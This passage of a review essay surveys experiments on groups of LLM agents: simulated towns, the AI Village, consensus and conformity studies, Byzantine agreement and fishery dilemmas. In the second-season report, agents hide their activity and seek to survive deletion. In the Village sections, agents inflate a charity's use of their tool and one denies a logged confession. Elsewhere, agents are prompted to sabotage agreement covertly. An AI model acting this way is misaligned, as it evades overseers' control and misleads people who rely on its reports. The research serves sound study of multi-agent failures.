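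### How far the results can be trusted

Several commentators objected to the set-up. A Substack article about *Emergence World* praised its public replays and its use of current models, but pointed out that the company had designed the tools and incentives, that ten agents is a small group, and that chance affects the results. *The World that deleted itself*, in reamby, objected that a designed town is not a neutral place, and that its makers decided in advance what would count as stability or collapse.

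The second complaint has some merit. The researchers labelled each world's ending themselves, using written definitions. They labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction" even though all ten agents had died and the definition of that term requires an intact population.

The decision to supply violent tools is easier to defend. Akkil and colleagues say they included these tools to create moral dilemmas, and every world had the same ones, so the tools can't explain why Claude's agents didn't use them. But their inclusion means the results can't be used to estimate how often agents would turn violent elsewhere, since an agent that books appointments, for example, has no tool for arson.

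The counts need more scrutiny than they have had, because the sources are inconsistent. For the mixed world, the company's post gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 fires set by Flora, while an appendix to the same paper lists 56. The post and the paper also differ on whether the Claude world or the mixed world had the highest participation in voting. The broad picture still holds, since 237 and 352 are both far from zero, but small differences in the counts are too unreliable to support conclusions.

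Crimes in the mixed world levelled off in the second week, which according to the company's post was when seven of the agents died. The paper's suggestion that the agents may have begun to restrain one another therefore needs correcting.

The choice of models is another limitation. Three of the four were the small, cheap versions that vendors sell alongside their best ones, and all four now have successors. Akkil and colleagues chose them because 15 days of constant calls are expensive. We don't know whether better models would starve as the GPT-5-mini agents did, but it seems unlikely, since recharging on time is not hard.

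The experiment's main limitation on the question of size is that every world had ten agents, so it can't show whether failures grow with N. Even at that one size, worlds ended with anywhere from zero to ten survivors. If a researcher ran a town of 10 agents on one model and a town of 100 on another, and the larger one collapsed, the difference in models alone could be the cause. A fair test therefore needs more than one model at each size. Researchers also shouldn't assume that larger groups are more erratic, because some are easier to predict, as the next section describes.

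### The second season

Emergence AI began a second season on 29 June 2026. Its chief executive said in an interview with Journal du Net, *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), that each world again had ten agents, with the same characters and roles. The company added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral and introduced "black swan" events, which are shocks the agents had no reason to expect.

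The results came out in September. 杨 reported in *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that the company ran seven worlds for 16 days and exposed them to events such as phishing attacks and disinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted a false claim from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a member of their group. Agents also developed a language that human observers found hard to follow, and tried to hide what they were doing. When they believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

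These failures differ from those of the first season. The vote stands out because the town's legal procedure did the harm. The 70% threshold protects an agent from a few enemies, but it offers little protection if seven agents believe the same lie. The second season is not a straightforward replication because the company changed the events as well as the models, and either change could explain why a world ended differently. Other researchers have since rebuilt the town with rules that the engine enforces.

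### The AI Village

The AI Village is more realistic than Emergence World but less controlled. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, started it with four agents that ran for two hours a day. More than a year later, it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer.

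The agents run on models from several companies. Each has its own computer, and they share a group chat, email and online documents. Every one to three weeks they get a new goal, such as opening an online shop, raising money for charity or reducing global poverty. They deal with real organisations, so their mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part.

**Memory** causes many of the problems. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it, and later summarises the summary. These summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop doubts. An agent that skimmed a document might later read in its own file that it checked the document thoroughly, and it has no reason to doubt this. Smallville's agents failed to retrieve memories that still existed, whereas here the missing details are gone from the file. An agent can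 often recover them by searching the Village's logs, but agents rarely do. They also write guides for newcomers without telling the newcomers about them, and record lessons that they later have to learn again.

**False beliefs** become harder to correct once several agents hold them. The agents once invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When the people in charge told them it didn't exist, the agents took the correction for gaslighting. They treated the logs of their search as proof that there had been something to find.

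Another false belief grew with each retelling. The agents had built a tool to check who qualifies for welfare benefits, and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite and probably automatic refusal. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful, and saved a note in memory to mention this to everyone they approached. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

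A group can also abandon a true belief through discussion. In a game with secret saboteurs, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally confessed in the group chat. When another agent noticed, the first denied it, even after a third produced the logs with the time of the message. Some of the others couldn't find the message, and the agent that had been right apologised for spreading unverified information. AgentVerse's maths agents gave up correct answers in much the same way, but they had no log to consult.

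Agents also have trouble stopping at the right time. When asked to think of a use for human helpers, the agents took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones. Each agent praised the last idea and added another. At other times they stopped too early. When one agent announced that it was finished for the day, others did the same.

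These cases show that such failures happen outside a simulated town, and the logs often show how. But we can't infer how common the failures are, because Kozobarich selects memorable incidents and there is no count of false beliefs that the agents corrected before anyone noticed them. Kozobarich also says that the Village is not a controlled experiment.

The Village also cannot isolate the effect of growth. It went from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day, or from 8 agent-hours to 216, so incidents could rise 27-fold without the agents becoming less reliable. The number of possible pairs of agents rose from 6 to 351, which could have made matters worse, while newer models could have made them better. The goals also changed every few weeks, so comparing the early Village with the later one mixes all these effects.

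The evidence that conversation can create false memories is stronger. Kozobarich cites an experiment on the "Mandela effect" (false memories that many people share). Agents joined discussions where other agents used made-up evidence to argue for false claims, and later reported those claims as their own memories. This supports the explanation for the Village's invented document, but it doesn't show that agents in a group of 27 are more easily misled than agents in a group of four. To test that, AI Digest could run a second village with four of its current agents, the same goals and the same hours, and count the false claims that end up in each agent's memory.

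## Can a larger group still agree, and is its choice easier to predict?

Two 2026 studies seem to give opposite answers. In one, agents agree less easily as their group grows, and past a certain size they practically never do. In the other, large groups nearly always agree, and their choice becomes so predictable that every run ends the same way. Both studies use simple games with no right answer. Both also vary the group size while keeping the model and rules the same, which nobody did in Smallville, Emergence World or the AI Village.

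### Agents that see everyone's choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", with the group evenly split at the start. At each step, the harness picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt didn't mention majorities or agreement, and the agents had no memory. The harness also kept swapping the two letters to cancel out any preference for one of them. A round is N steps, where N is the number of agents, so each agent gets about one turn per round.

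Within ten rounds, groups of 50 agents using GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, while groups using GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agreed in none. Groups using Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in that time.

One number, m, describes the state of such a group:

m = (agents for k − agents for z) / N

It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For example, 50 agents split 35 to 15 have an m of 0.4. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose k at each value of m. For nine of their ten models, the results fit one formula:

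P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees. If the group is split 35 to 15, an agent joins the larger side 50% of the time when β is 0, 69% when it is 1 and 92% when it is 3. Much of the theory already existed because physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with one another.

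### How strong the majority force must be

Count a choice of k as +1 and a choice of z as −1. An agent that takes its turn then makes a choice worth 2P(m) − 1 on average, which equals tanh(βm). The choice it replaces was worth m on average. So in each round m changes by roughly

tanh(βm) − m

The group comes to rest where this is zero, at a value m* for which

m* = tanh(βm*)

An even split (m* = 0) always satisfies this equation, but the group doesn't always stay there. When m is small, tanh(βm) is almost the same as βm, so the change is about (β − 1)m. A small majority therefore shrinks back towards an even split if β is below 1, and grows if β is above 1. It grows until m settles at a resting point, which is 0.86 when β is 1.5 and 0.96 when β is 2.

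Even 0.96 falls short of full agreement. In a group of 50, it means that about one agent disagrees with the rest at any given moment. When β is large, the share of dissenters is about e^(−2β), so their expected number is N × e^(−2β). This falls to one when

β = (ln N) / 2

Above this threshold, the last dissenter soon switches by chance and the whole group agrees. Well below it, the group needs a rare coincidence to agree fully, and the expected time until that happens grows exponentially with N.

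The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive this approximate threshold by comparing the gap between m* and 1 with the size of random fluctuations. Solving their equation without rounding gives (ln 2N)/2, which is 0.35 higher for every group size.

The threshold rises with N because full agreement allows no dissenters. If β is 2.5 in every group, a group of 50 has 0.3 dissenters on average and a group of 1,000 has about seven. Agents in the larger group follow the majority just as strongly, but 993 agents out of 1,000 agreeing still counts as a failure to agree.

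### The critical group size

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, while the β needed for agreement rose. The critical group size is where the two meet. De Marzo and colleagues estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. The GPT-4 Turbo figure is weakly supported, because their test of how long agreement takes included only one run with 1,000 agents.

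They also ran an experiment that started with 150 agents on Llama 3 70B. Whenever a group failed to agree, they split it by opinion and ran each part separately. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

The final version, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, was published in *Science Advances* in 2026. It again covers ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and the limits reported in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* match those of the preprint. It therefore does not show how the models of 2026 would do.

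The critical size was larger for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical size with Dunbar's number, the 200 or so people with whom a person can supposedly maintain relationships, and say that the best models exceed it. The comparison is loose, because maintaining a relationship takes much more than reading a letter next to a name.

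Difficulty counting long lists is not the main reason β falls. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by showing the models sequences of letters and asking which letter was more frequent. When the two letters were nearly equally common, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84% of the time with 51 letters and 80% with 501, even though it couldn't follow a majority in a group of 20. The wording of the prompt may matter more, because the opinion prompt, unlike the counting prompt, doesn't ask for the majority and leaves the model to decide what the list is for.

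With newer models, β may not fall at all as groups grow. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured it for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents, using only three pairs of opinions, and it stayed level or rose slightly. The newer models may not be the only reason for the difference, because the opinions were also real, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and the prompt called the others "AI agents" instead of "friends". Still, it seems unwise to treat 30 or 80 as a limit for LLM agents in general. Even a constant β would mean a critical size, at N = e^(2β), but this could be large, about 3,000 if β is 4.

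### The naming game

In the naming game, agents never see the whole group. The harness pairs two agents at random, and each picks a word without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees its partner's word. It remembers its last five encounters, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 agents play this game with ten letters to choose from. With three of the four models they tested, the groups settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached a consensus in a similar number of rounds.

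*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, whose final version Flint, Aiello and colleagues published in August 2026, reduces the choice to two words and varies the size of the group. Calling a model for every encounter would be far too expensive in a large group, so Flint and colleagues relied on the agents' short memory to avoid it. Each agent remembers up to five encounters, and each encounter can take four forms because the agent and its partner each used one of two words. An agent can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states.

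For each state, Flint and colleagues gave the model the matching prompt and recorded the scores, w₁ and w₂, that it assigned to the two words as the next token. They turned the scores into a probability:

P(word 1) = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

T is the temperature, which was set to 0.5. Each simulated agent then looked up the probability for its current memory in a table and drew a word at random. According to Quadir's announcement for City St George's, University of London, the simulated groups had up to a million agents.

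The largest groups therefore contain no running language model. This shortcut is reasonable because the table covers everything an agent can remember, and direct runs with LLM agents gave closely matching results. But it wouldn't work for agents like Smallville's, whose memories can contain any text.

### Groups with preferences that their members lack

An agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, shows its individual bias. Flint and colleagues compared this with what groups of 24 agents settled on, using four models and eleven pairs of socially sensitive words. Interaction changed the bias in three ways:

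- It amplified a bias. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that leaned further that way.
- It created one. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- It reversed one. Single agents on Llama 3.1 70B preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The direction also depended on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", groups running Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Single agents had almost the same initial preference on all four models.

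Ashery and colleagues traced how neutral agents can produce such a collective bias, using Llama 3.1 70B and the letters Q and M. Agents chose M first 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. On their second turn, agents nearly always kept their letter if their first encounter had been a match and nearly always switched if it had not. The two letters were still about equally common.

The bias toward M appeared on the third turn, among agents whose first two encounters were both mismatches. Those that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time on that turn. Agents then matched on M more often, which gave them more reason to choose it again.

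So these agents were neutral only in their first choice. The model was already biased in how it responded to certain histories, which a test with an empty memory couldn't detect. Flint and colleagues worked out what whole populations would do from a single model's answers, which shows that a group can't create such a bias from nothing. Testing models one at a time can therefore reveal a collective bias, if the tests include the histories an agent would meet in a group and someone then simulates the group.

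A simpler model helps show that memory is what matters. The supplement to the preprint *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025) describes a classic version of the game in which each agent has a fixed bias and keeps a list of words. If the hearer already knows the speaker's word, both drop all their other words; otherwise, the hearer adds the word to its list. This version amplifies a bias but never creates or reverses one.

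### Why a larger group's choice is easier to predict

Flint and colleagues call the word that a group favours the strong word and the other one the weak word. For "White" and "African", groups of GPT-4o agents that reached a consensus chose the strong word, "African", this often:

| Agents | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

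In a group of three, the first few encounters largely decide the outcome, and they depend on luck. In a group of 1,000, early luck favours "White" in some pairs and "African" in others, so it mostly cancels out and leaves the small bias in how agents respond to their memories. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time gives a majority of heads in 57% of sets of three tosses, but in 99.9% of sets of 1,001.

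To see what happens without any luck, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for an infinitely large group. If xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts the agents that leave state k because an encounter changes their memory, and the second counts those that enter it. Agents in states i and j meet with frequency xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first of them ends up in state k. The equation is called a mean-field equation because each agent responds to the population average instead of to particular neighbours.

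A group can stay in consensus on either word once every memory contains only that word. For most combinations of model and word pair, the equation shows either that the consensus on the weak word is unstable, so a small disturbance grows until the group leaves it, or that both consensuses are stable but a group that starts with empty memories agrees on the strong word.

The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". This effect has no single critical group size, even for one model. However, large Llama groups often failed to settle on either word when the pair was "old" and "young" or "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", the equation shows that consensus on either word is unstable, so the group keeps using a mixture.

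Flint and colleagues also ran a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Larger groups were still more predictable. Because this version was expensive to run, they tried fewer group sizes and didn't fully test whether biases also reverse.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies differ in what agents see and remember, and also in what the researchers measured.

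| | De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia | Flint and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | Every other agent's current choice | One partner's choice |
| What it remembers | Nothing | Its last five encounters |
| Longest prompt as N grows | Gets longer | Stays the same |
| Bias towards one option | Cancelled by swapping the letters | Left in place |
| Standard for agreement | Every agent holds the same choice | 98% of recent encounters match |
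| Effect of a larger N | Full agreement becomes harder | The same word wins more often |

In the majority-following experiments, adding agents changes every agent's prompt, and the model may respond differently to a list of 500 names than to a list of 20. In the naming game, group size can't affect how an individual agent chooses, because agents use the same lookup table whether the group has three members or a million. A larger group therefore only reduces the role of luck.

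The studies also address two different questions, whether a group will agree and which option it will choose if it does. A group can be highly predictable in one respect and not in the other. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia deliberately removed the bias between the letters k and z, so their groups should settle on each about equally often, regardless of group size.

The standards for agreement differ too. If ten agents in a group of 1,000 pick the wrong word at any moment, about 2% of encounters fail. That group would just meet the naming game's standard but fail the test of full agreement.

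No experiment has yet shown which of these differences matters most. Researchers could repeat the majority-following game while showing each agent a random sample of 20 others, whatever the size of the group. If β then stopped falling as groups grew for the older models, the growing list would be the likely cause of the earlier decline.

### A predictable choice can be a bad one

A group that settles on the same word every time is easier to plan for, but the word isn't necessarily a good choice. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what agents prefer alone and what their group settles on. Neither word is correct, so a reversal from "straight" to "gay" is no more harmful than the original preference, but the same process could affect choices that do matter.

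De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues went a step further by using opinions that the models care about to different degrees. They added a bias, h, to the formula for majority-following:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The bias toward one option affects an agent as extra supporters of that option would. With an h of 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group behaves as a neutral agent would if that option led by 60 to 40.

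When 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards "gender self-identification". When 90% started with "biological sex classification", the group nearly always stayed with it, even though each agent was biased towards the other option. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the bias was strong enough that the group always ended up at "renewable energy".

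A group can get stuck in this way if β is above 1 and h, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3, so stronger conformity can hold a group in a position that its members dislike more. By this test, more than 60% of 100 opinion pairs could trap a group on Gemma 3 27B, about 60% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% on GPT-5 mini. Larger models in the same family usually had a higher β, so the problem may get worse as models improve. Size could add to it, since h tended to shrink in larger groups.

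AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about this research, says that such groups end up "collectively making the wrong decisions". This goes beyond the evidence, because the 100 pairs include coffee and tea, and most of the others are political questions on which people disagree. The experiments do show that a unanimous group may hold a view that most of its members would reject if they started from an even split, so unanimity among copies of one model is weak evidence of what the model prefers.

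### How few agents can change a convention

Stubborn agents, which never change their minds, can give a group a lopsided start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 of them to a group of 50 ordinary agents, and the group moved to the opinion it had disfavoured. It stayed there after the 35 had left. The ordinary agents had no memory, so the group stayed because each of them could still see the majority. By contrast, 225 stubborn agents couldn't make a lasting change to a group that preferred renewable energy.

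Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test in the naming game. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, so that the group had a firm convention, and then added a committed minority, which is a set of agents that always use the other letter. The share needed to overturn the convention varied enormously:

- With Llama 3 70B, 2% was enough to overturn the weaker letter. In a group of 48, that is a single agent.
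- With Llama 2 70B, it took up to 67%, which is no longer a minority.
- With Llama 3.1 70B, the weaker letter gave way to the stronger one with no committed agents at all.

In experiments with people, dislodging a convention took a minority of about 25%. The strong letter always took a larger minority to dislodge than the weak one, so choosing a convention that the model already favours should help protect it in a group of agents.

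These tests didn't vary group size for the same model, so they don't show whether larger groups are easier to overturn. If the threshold is a fixed share, as De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues' theory assumes, an attacker needs twice as many agents to overturn a group twice as large. But agents respond to what they see, which may not reflect how many agents hold each view. On a network where anyone can post as often as they like, a small faction that posts ten times as much as everyone else could look like a majority.

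### Agreeing through discussion

Two experiments with agents whose prompts told them to agree give reason to doubt De Marzo's claim that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. De Marzo made the claim in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random whole number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on any one of these numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

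With no faulty agents, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance if the runs were split evenly among the three group sizes. In most failed runs, the group ran out of time without agreeing.

Agreement depended more on the model than on the size of the group. Agents on Qwen3-14B agreed in 67.4% of runs and agents on Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Telling agents in the prompt that some of them might be malicious also lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate, from 75.4% when the prompt said that all of them were honest to 59.1%, even though there were no malicious agents in either case.

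Sixteen agents fail at this while 1,000 can agree on a letter, probably in part because most of the sixteen start with different numbers, so at first there is no majority to follow. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ashery and colleagues' groups reached a consensus even with 26 letters to choose from. Their models had at least 70 billion parameters where the size is public, while Berdoz and colleagues' had 8 or 14 billion. Today's best models might agree far more often, but it is unknown whether their success would still fall as N grows.

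### Agreeing despite faulty members

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones on Qwen3-14B, and prompted the faulty agents to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced the number of agreements. The faulty agents rarely tricked a group into ending the game with an invalid result. They mostly kept it from finishing, which in practice is easier to notice than agreement on something wrong.

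Computer scientists have studied this problem, called Byzantine agreement, since 1980. A Byzantine member is one that may fail in any way, including by lying. A classic theorem shows that N members can be sure to agree despite B Byzantine ones only if N is at least 3B + 1. When N is that large, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists, but agents won't necessarily find it by themselves.

Anand and Pappas (2026) tested this in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* with 15 honest agents on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The agents again had to agree on a number from 0 to 50, but they exchanged only numbers and saw only the previous round. By the theorem, 15 honest agents can cope with up to seven faulty ones. In one set of ten runs per condition, they agreed 70% of the time with no faulty agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. With so few runs the exact figures are unreliable, but agreement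 clearly broke down well below the theoretical limit. Giving the agents more rounds didn't help.

Anand and Pappas enlarged the group only by adding faulty agents, so its size and its share of faulty members rose together. The experiment therefore can't separate their effects.

They also tried a remedy from the older research. Before each honest agent made its next proposal, an ordinary program sorted the numbers the agent had received and removed the B lowest and the B highest. Agreement rose to about 100%. The program doesn't need an exact count of the faulty agents. When it removed six numbers from each end, groups with zero, two or four faulty agents agreed in every run.

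Most surprisingly, when there were no faulty agents, removing twelve numbers raised agreement from 60% to 100%, even though it left each agent only two or three to look at. With no one to guard against, the agents must have benefited from seeing fewer numbers that were closer together. This suggests that a larger group might agree more easily if each member saw fewer of the others' numbers.

The faulty agents didn't know the program existed, and they pushed towards very high or very low numbers, which are the ones it removes. A faulty agent could get past this remedy by proposing ordinary-looking numbers and changing them every round.

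## Do agents exhaust shared resources sooner when there are more of them?

An agent gives nothing up by settling on the same letter as its neighbours. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by taking more, but all lose if all do so, and an agent that holds back gives up that gain. Adding agents can make the dilemma worse because each agent's sustainable share may shrink and each agent bears less of the damage it causes. Few experiments separate these two effects.

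### Two ways to crowd a lake

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If five agents take 10 tons each, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and they can repeat this indefinitely. If they take 12 tons each, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 tons they want to catch.

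Overfishing still benefits the individual. Catching one extra ton leaves the lake two tons short the next month, so the group must catch two tons less to let it recover. A lone fisher would lose two tons to gain one, but an agent in a group of five that splits the loss equally would lose only 0.4 tons for the same gain.

| | 5 agents, 100-ton lake | 10 agents, 100-ton lake | 10 agents, 200-ton lake |
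|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable catch per agent | 10 tons | 5 tons | 10 tons |
| If every agent takes 10 tons | Lake recovers | Lake is empty in the first month | Lake recovers |
| What an agent loses by taking one extra ton | 0.4 tons | 0.2 tons | 0.2 tons |

Agents can cope with a smaller share if they know how many agents there are and can calculate that share. If the lake doubles in size along with the number of agents, each agent's share stays the same, but the temptation to overfish is still stronger than in the group of five.

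### GovSim and its five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned this lake into a test called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model and with memories like those of Smallville's inhabitants, decide in private how much to fish. The harness then reveals the catches, the agents talk, and the fish double. A run lasts up to twelve months and ends early if fewer than five tons of fish remain. Two other scenarios, a pasture for sheep and a river that factories pollute, use the same mathematics.

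Of the 45 combinations of fifteen models and three scenarios, 43 ended in collapse. The exceptions were GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the fishery. Most of the smaller models emptied the lake in the first month.

Much of this overuse seems to come from poor reasoning about consequences rather than greed. GPT-4 kept the lake stocked for all twelve months but ruined the pasture after two, although the arithmetic was the same in both cases. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch alone, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

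Telling each agent, in one added sentence, that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues call this universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which may have helped them more than the moral idea did.

Talking helped too. When the agents on the four most successful models could not communicate, they overused the resource by 22%. When they could talk, they agreed in most conversations on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. An agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject.

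Piatti and colleagues left larger populations to future work, noting that every agent has to process what all the others say and do. GovSim's collapses are therefore evidence only about groups of five agents sharing a lake that could feed them all.

### Newer models and smaller shares

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran a version of the fishery with eight newer models, again with five agents per run. Each agent needed seven tons per round and left the game for good if it fell short. In the variant where agents could talk but not pass laws, the lake and at least one agent lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of 40 runs.

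This is much better than the 2024 results, though the seven-ton requirement may have helped. Five agents that take exactly what they need use 35 tons, well below the sustainable 50. The GPT-5.4 Mini agents seem to have done this. They caught 70% of the sustainable maximum, shared it equally and all survived in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents ruined the lake in every run, after 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's agents never ruined the lake, but on average more than three of the five starved.

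Rehm then lowered the lake's capacity during the run, to either 65 or 56 tons. The sustainable catch per agent dropped from 10 tons to 6.5 or 5.6, and in both cases the lake survived in only 20% of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini went from five successes in five runs to none. Taking seven tons each had been safe before, but it now exceeded what the lake could replace.

There were five agents throughout, so less food per agent can ruin a lake without any increase in numbers. Some of the drop may have come from the change itself, since agents had to notice the decline and adjust. In the smallest lake, restraint also meant that somebody would starve unless the group had savings. Still, ten agents on the original lake would each have a share of only five tons, less than in either of Rehm's shrunken lakes. If they behaved like Rehm's agents, they would probably exhaust it sooner.

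Rules and leaders may reduce this effect. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that elected leaders increased survival time by 128.6% in another GovSim variant.

### Hundreds of agents with enough for each

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied the number of agents. To make this affordable, they called the models only before the game. They told each model to be either "Collective" or "Selfish" (or one of three synonyms of each), and the model wrote a strategy in words and then translated it into Python code. The code played all 20 rounds and had access to how many other agents had cooperated in each earlier round, but not which ones.

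Willis and colleagues collected 9,216 such strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The players could not talk to each other. Their code could react to events, but the models could not change their plans during play. The results therefore describe what models plan to do in a dilemma, which may differ from what live agents would do.

There were three games:

- In the **public goods game**, a player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and splits them equally among the players.
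- In the **collective risk game**, everyone receives two units if at least half of the players contribute, whether or not they did so themselves.
- In the **shared resource game**, players extract either a restrained amount or twice as much from a stock that regrows. If all of them take the larger amount from a full stock, nothing is left after one round.

The first runs used groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents, with strategies from a single model in every mixture of Collective and Selfish. In the shared resource game, groups using only Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size. Groups with a Selfish majority did worse the larger they were. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but even an entirely Collective group of 64 reached only about half of the possible welfare.

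Willis and colleagues then added competitive selection. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that used one model and one attitude. After four games, each user compared results with another user picked at random, and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this, where 0% welfare is the worst possible total and 100% the best:

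| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Scarcity per head can't explain the last row, because the stock was four units per player at both sizes. Willis and colleagues suggest that chance protects cooperation in small groups. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective. Such a group does well, and others copy its members. An all-Collective group of 64 would almost never form, so nearly every cooperator shares a group with free-riders who earn more than it does.

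Agents also have less incentive to cooperate in larger groups. In the public goods game, an agent gets back 0.5 units for each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64. This is the second effect in the lake example, and it occurs whenever a larger group shares one resource.

This is good evidence that N itself can matter, but the harm came mainly through selection. Users abandoned the cooperative strategies, so strategies did not have to become greedier as the group grew. Where one company runs every agent and fixes their instructions, nobody can switch strategies, so the results for the all-Collective groups are a better guide. Willis and colleagues tested selection at only two group sizes, so their results don't show whether the decline is gradual or sudden.

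### "Lord of the Flies" with three or four players

Some resources don't run out but can be overloaded, such as a power supply that delivers a fixed amount every hour. Mori and Johnson (2026) tested LLM agents on such a resource in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. In each round, each of N agents decides whether to request one unit from a system with capacity C. If no more than C agents request a unit, they each gain a point and the others lose one. If more than C do, the system overloads, and the agents that made requests lose a point while the others gain one. The agents know N, C and the total number of requests in recent rounds, but can't communicate.

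Mori and Johnson sorted the agents into three types by their behaviour:

- **Opportunistic** agents (48%) made a request in 85% of rounds and seldom got anything, because the system was usually overloaded when they tried.
- **Aggressive** agents (27%) made a request in 59% of rounds, despite their name, and were the most successful.
- **Conservative** agents (25%) made a request in 20% of rounds. Their longest stretch without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds.

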